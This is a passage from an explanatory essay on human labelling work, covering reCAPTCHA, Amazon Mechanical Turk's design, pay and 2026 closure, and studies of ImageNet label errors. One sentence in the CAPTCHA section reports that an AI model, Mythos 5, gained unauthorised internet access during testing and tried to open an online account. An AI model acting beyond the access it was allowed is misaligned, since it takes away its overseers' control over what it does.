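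Von Ahn and colleagues knew that programs might eventually pass the test, and presented this as an advantage. The control words came from the roughly 4% of words in scanned books that both text-recognition programs had failed to read, so a program that could pass half the challenges could read about another 2% of all the words in those books. Anyone who wrote such a program would have advanced text recognition, which would help libraries, though websites would then need a new test.

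In 2014 Google reported that a program it had built to read house numbers in Street View could also solve reCAPTCHA's distorted text 99.8% of the time (Tech Monitor, *Google builds algorithm that solves its own CAPTCHAs*). The program was about 90% accurate on the house numbers (Engadget, *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system*, 2014). Vinay Shet, reCAPTCHA's product manager, concluded that "relying on distorted text alone isn't enough".

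It is hard to tell how much reCAPTCHA's own answers sped up software's progress at reading distorted words. Developers also had labels from other sources, and better models would eventually have read the words anyway. But a company that uses a puzzle to collect training data has less reason than most to expect the puzzle to stay hard, because the answers can be used to train models to solve it.

### How much time it takes, and for whose benefit

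In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) measured how long people take to complete reCAPTCHA version 2 when they don't know they are in a study. For 13 months, the researchers ran it on the pages where students at a computing school of the University of California, Irvine, created accounts or reset passwords. They recorded about 9,000 completed challenges from more than 3,600 people and told them about the study afterwards.

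Participants took an average of 1.85 seconds to tick the box and 10.3 seconds when pictures followed. The timing records did not show who had seen pictures, so the researchers used Google's figure that 80% of people needed only the box and assigned the fastest 80% of times to that group. This would have misclassified anyone who was slow to tick the box or quick with the pictures, so the real gap is probably smaller. Most participants were also young, used to computers and close to the server, so other people may well take longer.

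The researchers also estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. People spent 497 million of these hours on the distorted text of version 1 and 322 million on version 2. Both figures assume 100 million challenges a day throughout, based on a Google page from 2010. If the true average was half that, the hours would also be halved.

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate that the labels are worth $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion each time they are sold, but this estimate is weak. They multiplied 250 billion challenges by the price of a Google labelling service, as if every challenge had labelled a new item. But reCAPTCHA gave the same word to several people, and one of the two words in each challenge already had an answer. In a later version of their article, *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* (2025), they concede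 that an economist would consider their analysis amateurish.

Searles and colleagues are harshest about reCAPTCHA's purpose. By 2016 other researchers had shown that programs could pass both the checkbox and the picture tests, yet Google kept using them. In 2023 Searles and colleagues concluded that version 2 was really a source of free labelling and of tracking cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. They called it a "cookie farm for advertising profit masquerading as a security service". In 2025 they wrote only that this conclusion was "not far-fetched".

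The softer wording is closer to what they can show, because they had no evidence of what Google did with the data, and a barrier that some programs can pass may still be worth having if it makes abuse slower or more expensive. The accusation about labelling also fits version 2 poorly, because four out of five visitors only ticked a box and labelled nothing. reCAPTCHA does use cookies, but Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* says they are for risk analysis, and in 2020 Google said it never used reCAPTCHA data for personalised advertising.

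### Consent to unpaid work

Players of the ESP Game chose to play, but most people who transcribed words for reCAPTCHA were "completely unaware that they're helping out", according to Yong (2008) in *Using our powers for good*. Refusing meant giving up the account or ticket they wanted. Datamation pointed out that even someone who boycotted Google could end up working for it, because other companies' websites used the test. It still considered the arrangement worthwhile because everyone benefited from the books and maps.

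The best defence of reCAPTCHA is that visitors would have had to solve a CAPTCHA anyway, and the two scanned words took no longer than random characters. The forum user who quoted Google's page added that Google provided free protection against spam and could fairly expect something in return. Von Ahn and colleagues reported that some people accepted the test more readily because it helped to digitise books.

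This defence is persuasive for the early service, when the test kept programs out and the results went into digitised books. But being happy to help a library doesn't mean agreeing to help a company with its maps, and someone trying to buy a ticket won't see a notice on a product page. The defence also depends on the test working. Once programs can pass a picture challenge, it is harder to justify taking ten seconds of a visitor's time for security. The service could have met most of the objection with little effort by saying beside the puzzle who would use the answer and offering an option that produced no label.

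### CAPTCHAs in 2026

Visual challenges no longer reliably separate people from software. One system passed about 85% of challenges across 16 types, according to a research abstract that Schneier quotes in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 completed all 48 levels of a web game that parodies these tests, with tasks such as drawing a perfect circle.

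Some AI agents still struggle with CAPTCHAs. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had gained unauthorised internet access during testing, got stuck at a CAPTCHA while trying to open an account on a software index. It had to find the shape that didn't match the others, and it went back and forth over the same images until the challenge expired, according to the account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026). A failed attempt gives a website little protection because programs can keep trying, so von Ahn and colleagues counted a CAPTCHA as broken if a program could pass it even 5% of the time.

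Websites have been moving away from puzzles for years. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA, released in 2018, runs in the background and scores each visit from 0 to 1, with a score near 1 meaning the visitor is probably a person. According to Rijo, such scores can draw on cursor movements, typing rhythm, the browser's characteristics and Google's cookies, and most websites set the cut-off at 0.5. Visitors no longer transcribe or label anything, but they have to let software observe them. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, introduced a replacement called Turnstile in 2022. The company reported that it showed 91% fewer challenges and that the average time spent on one had fallen from 32 seconds to about one second.

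A website can also check the visitor's device. Since 2022, Apple's phones and computers have been able to present a token in which Apple confirms that the hardware is genuine. Visitors then don't have to solve a puzzle and are observed much less, but the token can't show whether a person is using the device.

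## Amazon Mechanical Turk: paid human tasks called by software, 2005 to 2026

Unlike reCAPTCHA users, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose their tasks from a list, earned a few cents for each, and knew that somebody was buying their answers. Amazon first built the system to label data for its own store, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). According to IEEE Spectrum, it worked so well that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, decided to sell it to other businesses. It opened in 2005 and is named after a chess-playing machine from 1769 that toured Europe with a chess master hidden inside.

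Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". A customer's program could send a question and get back an answer typed by a person, as if it had called another program. Amazon called the customer a requester, the person a worker, and the task a HIT, short for Human Intelligence Task.

### A function call that a person answers

Programmers divide programs into functions, each of which takes data and returns a result. The function below takes a photograph and returns "yes" or "no". It is pseudocode, a simplified program for human readers, but the names of the operations and settings come from Amazon's *Creating HITs* and related pages.

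```
function contains_dog(photo):
    task = CreateHIT(
        Title = "Is there a dog in this photograph?",
        Question = yes_or_no_form(photo),
        Reward = "0.05",              # dollars, to each worker
        MaxAssignments = 3,           # how many workers answer
        AssignmentDurationInSeconds = 300,
        LifetimeInSeconds = 86400,
        AutoApprovalDelayInSeconds = 172800,
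        QualificationRequirements = [approval rate of 95% or more])

    wait until three workers have answered
    answers = ListAssignmentsForHIT(task)

    for each answer in answers:
        if the answer shows no effort:
            RejectAssignment(answer, "a reason for the worker to read")
        else:
            ApproveAssignment(answer)

    return the commonest approved answer
```

The rest of the program can call `contains_dog(photo)` without any code that recognises dogs. Each worker has 300 seconds to finish after accepting the task, after which it goes to someone else. Amazon advised against very long limits in *HIT attributes*, because a worker who stopped partway would hold up the task and because a long limit with a small reward discouraged people. The task stays available for a day. Unlike an ordinary function call, it may find no one to carry it out, so a real program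 also needs a plan for that case.

After a worker submits an answer, the requester has two days to approve or reject it. If the requester does neither, the system approves it. Approval triggers two payments, the worker's reward and Amazon's fee, according to Amazon's *approveAssignment*. A worker whose answer is rejected is paid nothing and gets only a message, which Amazon's *RejectAssignment* required the requester to write.

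Amazon's fee was 20% of the reward, with a minimum of one cent per answer, so a one-cent task cost the requester two cents (Amazon's *Pricing*). The three answers about the photograph cost 18 cents in all. In 2015 Amazon added another 20% for tasks that ten or more workers answered. In an email quoted by SPSP (2015), a society of social psychologists, Amazon told requesters that this affected fewer than 0.3% of tasks, mostly surveys.

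The surcharge gave requesters a reason to split tasks into smaller batches. Ten answers at 5 cents each cost 70 cents as a single task but 60 cents as two batches of five. The system stopped workers from answering the same task twice but, by default, let them answer in both batches, as the Community Data Science Collective, a research group, noted in its advice to requesters. A requester who split a task could therefore end up with fewer than ten independent opinions.

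### Deciding who may answer

Requesters mixed in control items and paid several workers for the same task, as in other kinds of human-in-the-loop computation. They could also restrict a task to workers with a good record, usually measured by approval rate, the share of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters had approved. The Community Data Science Collective suggested requiring a rate of 95% and at least 1,000 approved tasks.

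A worker's approval rate measures how often requesters were willing to pay for the work, not how often the work was right. A requester who approves everything without looking raises careless workers' rates along with everyone else's. Workers could also protect their rates by returning tasks unfinished, since Amazon promised in its *FAQs* that doing so would not affect their approval rate.

Amazon had a stricter label of its own, the Masters qualification, which it said its statistical models granted automatically to the best workers. But *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) found that nobody who had joined after 2019 could get it, so the pool of workers available to requesters who required it could only shrink. Workers told the same researchers that minimum response times, another common check, didn't make them more careful, because they answered,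 did something else until the time was up, and then submitted.

### Estimating the workers and the answers together

Suppose three workers are asked whether a photograph shows a dog. Worker A, who is right 90% of the time, says yes. Workers B and C, who are each right 60% of the time, say no, so a majority vote returns "no".

If dogs appear in half of all photographs and the workers err independently, the chance of getting these three answers is

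- 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 when there is a dog, because A is right and the other two are wrong;
- 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 when there isn't, because A is wrong and the other two are right.

The probability of a dog is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, so the answer should be "yes", although the majority said "no".

The same calculation can be done as a weighted vote. A worker who is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for A and 0.41 each for B and C. It would take six workers like B to outvote A. A worker who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is usually right.

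Requesters don't know these accuracies. They can measure them with control items, or estimate them without any known answers, using a method the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. Their model gives each worker a separate set of error rates for each true answer, because someone may often miss a dog but rarely report one that isn't there. Like later models of this kind, it alternates between estimating those error rates and recalculating the probability of each answer.

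With A, B and C, the process would run over a very large number of photographs, half of them with dogs. The software would start from the majority answers, without any information about the workers.

| Round | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and of C | Chance that A is right when B and C both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 4 | 77% | 66% | 48% |
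| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| End | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The first round overestimates the accuracy of B and C because their own votes help decide the majority. By the sixth round, the model has started choosing A's answer when the workers disagree, and its estimates keep changing until they reach the true rates. The final model always chooses A's answer, which is right 90% of the time, whereas a majority vote among these three workers would be right 79% of the time.

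The method can do this because A agrees with B and with C more often than B and C agree with each other. If C copies B's answers, B and C agree on every photograph, so the model estimates that both have an error rate of zero, and only 60% of the labels are right.

### How many workers match an expert

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared Mechanical Turk workers with experts on five language tasks. The researchers paid $25.82 for 21,690 answers, ten for each item.

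One task was to rate the emotions in 100 news headlines. Workers scored each headline from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and rated how positive or negative it was. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. The researchers measured the correlation between each person's scores and the experts' average, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Across the six emotions, the correlation was 0.58 for a single expert against the other experts, 0.42 for a single worker, and 0.59 for the average of four workers.

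This is the origin of the often-repeated claim that four non-experts equal one expert, but four is an average over emotions that needed very different numbers of workers. Two workers were enough to match an expert on anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. Even ten workers fell short of one expert on fear. The experts also didn't agree with each other very well, so matching one was easier than it sounds.

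Two of the other tasks show what the method could and couldn't do:

- Workers read 800 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first. "Oil prices drop", for example, follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". The majority of ten workers matched the experts' labels 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such pairs.
- In 177 passages, workers chose whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their majority differed from the expert label only once, by nine votes to one, and the label was wrong. An expert had marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

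Snow and colleagues also tried weighting workers' votes. They used the formula from the Dawid–Skene model but estimated each worker's error rates from items that experts had labelled. This raised accuracy by about four percentage points on the sentence pairs and by 3.4 on an event-ordering task. Weighting helped partly because a few people did much of the work, so one careless worker among them could spoil a large share of the data.

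They then trained simple programs to predict the emotions in new headlines. For five of the seven scales, a program trained on one worker's rating per headline did better than a program trained on one expert's ratings. Snow and colleagues suspected that this was because the program learned the expert's own scoring habits, while the workers' ratings came from many people whose habits partly cancelled out. All the programs performed poorly, though, with an average correlation with the experts of 0.12 after training on an expert and 0.14 after training on workers.

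Workers finished some tasks much faster than others. Ten workers rated the similarity of 30 pairs of words in under 11 minutes, but the 8,000 judgements about sentence pairs took 89 hours. All five tasks asked for a number or a choice from a short list, so software could average or count the answers. Requesters who wanted workers to write sentences needed another way to check the results.

### Find-Fix-Verify

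Michael Bernstein and colleagues built such a method into Soylent, an addition to Microsoft Word that sent a writer's text to Mechanical Turk for editing. They often got poor work when they gave one person an open-ended job. About 30% of a worker's raw edits were bad, according to *Soylent: not the beverage, the MS Word add-in*, a review on a Virginia Tech class blog. Some bad edits came from "Lazy Turkers", who did as little as they could, and others from "Eager Beavers", who changed more than they were asked to.

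*Soylent* (2010) introduced Find-Fix-Verify, which divides the job among three groups of workers. To shorten a paragraph, it works like this:

1. **Find.** Several workers read the paragraph and mark passages that could be shorter. The software keeps the passages that workers mark most often, so it ignores one person's odd choice.
2. **Fix.** Other workers each see one of these passages and rewrite it. A lazy worker can't pick the easiest sentence, and an eager one can't rewrite the whole paragraph.
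3. **Verify.** A third group compares the rewrites and chooses the best.

The software can count marked passages and chosen rewrites as votes, even though the task is to write something. If 30% of rewrites are poor and workers err independently, three workers will all write a poor version 2.7% of the time, and voters will otherwise have at least one good version to choose from.

Soylent cut texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length, and its proofreading tool caught 67% of errors, according to *Reflection on "Soylent"*, another post on the class blog. When writers described a job in their own words, such as changing the tense of a passage, workers did what the writer intended 88% of the time. The proofreading figure points to a weakness of the method. Later workers can only repair what the first group marks, so an error that too few people notice goes back to the writer unchanged.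 The writer also pays at least three groups of people to read the text.

### What the work paid

Snow and colleagues paid $2 for their 7,000 emotion ratings, or a fifth of a cent for rating one headline on seven scales. At that price, a worker would have to rate a headline every second to earn $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used records from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser add-on that showed how much tasks paid per hour. The add-on recorded 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25.

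Working time is hard to measure on a market like this. Hara and colleagues first counted the time between accepting a task and submitting it. That overstates the hours of people who accept several tasks at once to reserve them, and leaves out time spent looking for the next task. Two other methods, which merged overlapping tasks and counted short gaps, gave median pay of $2.11 and $1.99 an hour, so the result doesn't depend much on the method. It may depend on who took part, because people who install a tool for finding better-paid tasks probably care more than most about their hourly pay.

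Unpaid work explains part of the low pay. Workers returned 12.8% of the tasks they accepted, and those tasks took up almost a third of the recorded hours. The add-on couldn't record why workers returned tasks, but some instructions may have made no sense and some pages may have failed to submit. Some workers probably also left tasks open while they were away, since the average returned task lasted over six minutes and the median only 28 seconds. But even if none of that time was work, excluding it would raise total pay per hour by only 47%, which would still leave most workers far below $7.25.

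A few large requesters explain the rest. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, and 4,473 requesters paid above the minimum wage. But one requester posted more than 400,000 of the recorded tasks, and low-paying requesters posted far more tasks than the others did. Copying out data from images paid around $1.20 an hour, while evaluating videos paid about $10. Workers could earn more by finding better tasks, but the site did little to help them tell which requesters paid fairly.

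### Rejection and the power to exclude

Hara and colleagues knew the outcome of about 30% of the tasks, and requesters had rejected only 0.6% of those. Rejection was therefore a minor problem in terms of lost pay.

Workers feared rejection because it lowered their approval rate, and more than a third of the recorded tasks required a minimum rate. Suppose a worker has 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and then a requester with a faulty control item rejects a batch of 200. The worker's approval rate falls from 100% to 83%. To get back to 95%, they need 2,800 approvals in a row, or about 32 hours of work at the median of 41 seconds per task. Until then, they can't take any task that requires 95%. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers returned tasks partly to avoid this risk, which would help explain both the low rejection rate and the many hours of unpaid work.

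Amazon gave requesters reasonable advice about rejecting work but did not enforce it. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* recommended rejecting only answers that clearly showed no effort, and called it "inappropriate" to punish workers for misunderstanding unclear instructions. Amazon's FAQs told workers that the company didn't decide on approvals, that they could write to the requester, and that some requesters did not read their messages every day. Requesters owned everything workers submitted, and the FAQs made no exception for work that requesters had refused to pay for.

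Amazon's terms called the site a "venue" and said the company was not involved in the tasks themselves. That was accurate for the content of the tasks, but Amazon did play a part in the market around them. It recorded the approval rates that decided who could work, chose the Masters, and suspended accounts. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* (2024) reports that hundreds of US workers lost access to their accounts, beginning on 16 May 2024, without a proper explanation or pay, probably because of a fault in Amazon's payment system.

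Workers built some of the missing protection themselves. Turkopticon began as software that let workers review requesters and warn one another about those who paid badly or rejected good work. Irani, in *Turkopticon*, dates the project from 2009. It later became an organisation run by workers, and in 2022 it petitioned Amazon to end the harm from mass rejections.

Krystal Kauffman, one of its organisers, started working on Mechanical Turk in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) rejects the argument that people like her freely accepted low pay, saying she had "no meaningful choice". She also describes security rules that could ban two members of one family for sharing an internet address.

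Krista Pawloski, another organiser, spoke more warmly of the work, which she said gave her meaningful income and flexible hours. She began during maternity leave in 2008 and went full time in 2012, after losing her job, so that she could care for a son with special needs. The two accounts are compatible, because people who could not take an ordinary job had good reason to value the site, but their lack of other options also made it hard to leave when they were treated badly.

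### Workers who used language models

ChatGPT gave workers a way to raise their hourly pay by finishing tasks faster. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tried to find out how many workers were using it. They paid workers $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical article into about 100 words, and collected 46 different summaries from 44 people.

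To judge the 46 new summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and summaries that ChatGPT had written from the same instructions. The classifier was right 99% of the time on test data. It rated 21 of the new summaries (46%) as more likely to come from a language model than from a person, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be synthetic.

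The published estimate of 33% to 46% therefore reflects only the difference between two settings of the classifier. The uncertainty from testing so few people is larger, and the two 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%.

Keystroke records support the classifier's results. Five people typed their whole summary into the page, and at the stricter setting the classifier marked all five summaries as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that had little wording in common with the abstract, it marked ten as synthetic. So some workers were almost certainly using ChatGPT. But Veselovsky and colleagues had chosen a task that is slow for people and easy for a language model. In 2023 a worker who only had to click "dog" or "no dog" would have saved little time by using a chatbot. News reports in 2026 cited the result to claim that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk's workers used AI for their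 tasks, but a study of 44 people writing summaries cannot establish that.

A larger follow-up by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), used Prolific, a rival site aimed at researchers. They estimated that about a third of 168 workers there used a language model. They then divided 720 people among nine versions of the task. With no restrictions, an estimated 28% used a model. The rate fell to 16% when workers were told directly not to use one and the page also either disabled copying and pasting or showed the abstract as an image. Asking people to use their own words made almost no difference. Of 31 workers whose speed or pasted text showed that they had used a model, only 11 admitted it afterwards.

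The synthetic summaries were good. They kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for human summaries, but they were much more alike than the human ones. They are useless to a researcher studying how people summarise. A customer who only wants summaries may not mind them, though asking the model directly would be cheaper.

Similar answers also defeat the quality checks. If three workers paste in the same model's answer, their three votes represent a single opinion. The Dawid–Skene model would treat them as it treats B and C when C copies B, giving them more weight than the worker who read the text and disagreed.

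### Models in place of workers

A requester can also leave out the worker and send the question to a model. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues cited studies in which models labelled text better than crowd workers. In one of them, GPT-4 labelled political messages on Twitter better than both crowd workers and experts, without seeing any labelled examples. In other studies at the time, models did badly at various labelling tasks, but models have improved so much since then that those failures are weak evidence about current ones.

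By 2026, AI systems were taking over some of the simple data tasks that had once gone to Mechanical Turk, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reported that AI laboratories now tended to buy human judgement from specialist companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts for difficult cases.

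Replacing workers with a model makes most sense where the task has a right answer and someone has checked the model on a sample. That check still needs labels from people. If a requester hires crowd workers to supply them and the workers ask the same model, the requester ends up comparing the model with its own answers, and it appears nearly perfect. A model also cannot replace people where the aim is to learn what people think or do, as in a survey. It can predict their answers, but checking the prediction requires surveying real people.

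### The closure

In 2018 Amazon began promoting Mechanical Turk as a source of training data for SageMaker, its tools for building machine-learning models. But Pawloski said that the company put fewer resources into improving the site, and that many workers moved to competitors.

By 30 June 2026, Amazon had announced that Mechanical Turk would accept no new customers from 30 July (Classmethod, 2026). Amazon said existing users would "not be impacted by this change" (Wheatley, 2026). On 25 August, news broke that the site would close on 30 September. According to Kauffman, only a fraction of users saw the banner announcing the closure, and most of the workers she met heard about it from one another. Amazon sent an email two days later.

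Amazon said in the banner that it regularly evaluated its services and had decided to close this one "following an assessment". It did not say what the assessment had found, name a replacement, or say how many people still worked on the platform. Many reports repeated a figure of more than 500,000 workers, which came from Amazon's product documentation and was not a recent count.

Others suggested three reasons: better models, workers using those models to do the tasks, and competitors with more specialised staff. All are plausible, but Amazon confirmed none of them. According to Classmethod's list, on 30 July Amazon also closed eight other parts of SageMaker to new customers, including tools for debugging and monitoring models, which have little to do with paying people for answers. The decision to turn away new customers may therefore have been part of a broader cutback. That would not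 explain why Amazon then shut Mechanical Turk down completely.

Pawloski said some insurance and travel companies still relied on the site and had about five weeks to find another supplier. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the last answers, after which the system approved any that remained. Workers originally had until the same date to confirm their payment details, but on 12 November Amazon extended their deadline to the end of the month.

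The closure also affected SageMaker Ground Truth, which manages labelling jobs, and Amazon Augmented AI, which sends a model's output to people for review. Both had stopped accepting new customers in July, and from 30 September their existing customers could no longer send work to Mechanical Turk's workers.

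## ImageNet: how the question put to workers shaped a dataset

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted into about 22,000 categories, such as "Burmese cat" and "school bus". A group at Princeton University published the first version in 2009. Whereas players of the ESP Game had chosen their own words, mostly obvious ones, ImageNet's designers chose the words first and asked workers on Mechanical Turk only to confirm that they matched the images.

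ImageNet mattered mainly because of a yearly competition that began in 2010 and used 1,000 of its categories. More than fifty institutions had taken part by the time Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues described it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million images and took the same test. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose label was not among the program's five best guesses. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, while a trained person's error is about 5%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) places this result at the centre of the deep learning revolution.

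### Candidates from search engines, votes from workers

The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges them from general to specific. A husky, for example, is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. For *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues found pictures for each category by typing its synonyms into several image search engines. They also added words from the category above it ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them over 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but typically only about one search result in ten was right.

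Workers saw a set of candidate images with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and picked every image that contained the object. The instructions encouraged them to include images in which the object was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, because the designers wanted variety. The definition specified which sense of a word like "bank" was meant, whereas a matched word in the ESP Game could leave the sense unclear.

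Some categories needed more votes than others. For each category, Deng and colleagues first had at least ten workers vote on every image in a random sample. From these votes they calculated how likely an image was to be correct after any combination of answers:

| Votes so far | Chance that it is a cat | Chance that it is a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 no | 7% | 23% |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 46% | 49% |
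| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |

For the remaining images, the software kept asking workers until this chance passed a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 95%, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. This shifts money from easy categories to hard ones.

The table also suggests that workers shared some mistakes. If they had erred independently, the first three rows would imply that an image with three yes votes has about a 96% chance of showing a Burmese cat, but the table gives 90%. Several workers probably mistook some of the same cats for Burmese.

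The first version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. A separate group of people checked images from randomly chosen categories at each level of the hierarchy and found that 99.7% were correct. By April 2010, about 49,000 workers had helped sort more than 160 million candidate images.

The 99.7% figure is the share of images that contain the object named in their label. It doesn't measure whether the label is the best description of the image. A photograph of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse could pass the check in any of those categories. The competition, however, required programs to choose one category out of 1,000, which no worker had done.

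### Two questions about the same photographs

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) compared the two questions directly in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. They took 10,000 of the 50,000 labelled images in the competition's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test because the official test labels are not public. For each image they gathered about 14 possible labels: the original and the top five predictions from each of ten models.

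Researchers first repeated ImageNet's question, asking workers whether an image contained an object of one class. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the original one. This happened even when workers saw only one object, because a person asked about one breed of terrier will probably say yes if they don't know that 23 others are on the list.

Tsipras and colleagues then showed a new group of workers the most accepted labels side by side and asked them to choose one label for each object and identify the main object. These workers picked far fewer labels per object. Much of the earlier confusion therefore came from the question rather than the pictures. Of the images, 2,156 contained objects from more than one class, and in 650 of these, most workers chose a main object that didn't match the label. For example, one image is labelled "pickelhaube",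 a spiked German helmet, but the military uniform worn with it is more prominent.

The original labels therefore depended heavily on the search engines. An image that came up in a search for "pickelhaube" could only enter ImageNet as a pickelhaube; workers could reject it, but they couldn't move it to "military uniform". If a search returned similar objects from the wrong class, workers who saw only one class at a time were likely to accept them. Workers had no way to separate some pairs of classes, such as "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", whose links to Wikipedia overlapped.

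The second question, which asks workers to choose the main object, has its own weaknesses. Workers agreed with the original label on only about 80% of images, and they were not always right. Most people can't tell 24 breeds of terrier apart, and a search engine that finds a breeder's website may do better. The choice of main object is also a matter of opinion. But this question is closer to the task the competition set for programs.

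### Models that learned the habits of the labels

If several labels fit a photograph equally well, a program that recognises everything in it still has to guess which one ImageNet used. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) calculated how often a random guess among the correct labels would match the original. It would do so for 29.9% of the images labelled "desktop computer", since most also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best models of the time matched the original label for 71.1% of these images. They had evidently learned which kinds of desk photograph come up in a search for "desktop computer", which is of little use outside ImageNet.

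Beyer and colleagues wanted a test that did not reward this, so they collected new labels, called ReaL, for "reassessed labels". Six models proposed labels for each validation image. When all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without asking anyone. They showed each of the remaining 24,889 images to five people, with up to eight proposed labels at a time. For every label, people answered yes, no or maybe, and were told to say yes or no only if they were 95% sure. The researchers combined the answers using the Dawid–Skene model. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote, since it might reflect expertise that the workers lacked.

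The researchers ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and dropped the other 3,163 images, which had no label. A model's answer now counted as correct if it matched any of an image's labels. By that standard, the original ImageNet labels were right 90.02% of the time, and two models did slightly better, at 90.55% and 90.54%. Progress had also slowed. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

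The method favours models in one respect, because people could accept only labels that a model or ImageNet had proposed. One of the two winners, BiT-L, had helped to propose labels, but the other, Noisy Student, had not, so this bias can't be the whole explanation. A bigger worry is that nobody looked again at the images on which all six models agreed with ImageNet. The models had learned from training images that workers had checked in the same way, so they may have repeated some of ImageNet's mistakes.

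Wrong labels also affected training. Beyer and colleagues removed the training images whose labels did not match BiT-L's predictions, about 10% of the total. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 76.4% on the original test when trained on the remaining images, compared with 76.0% when trained on all of them. With ten times as much training the gain was larger, from 75.9% to 77.4%, probably because longer training gives a network more time to memorise wrong labels.

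### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mistaken labels. A program flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images because a model's predictions made their labels look doubtful. For each flagged image, five Mechanical Turk workers said whether it matched the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the original label alone, the researchers counted that label as an error.

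They counted 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. These were of several kinds:

- In 1,428 cases, most workers preferred the model's suggestion.
- In 597, most said that both labels were right.
- In 293, most said that neither was.
- In the other 598, there was no majority.

Only the labels in the first group, 2.9% of the validation set, have a clear replacement. But the researchers checked only the images that the program had flagged, so the true number of errors could be much higher.

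Correcting these labels did not change the ranking of the models. But Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger models were better at learning everything in the data, including its regular mistakes. If mislabelled images became 6% more common in the test, the small ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A company whose data is messier than ImageNet could therefore pick the worse model without noticing.

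### The replication dispute

By 2019 researchers had been tuning their models on the same ImageNet validation images for years, which might have inflated the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new set of 10,000 images. They took candidates from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave workers nearly the same task. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's best guess matches the label, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

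The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were probably a little harder.

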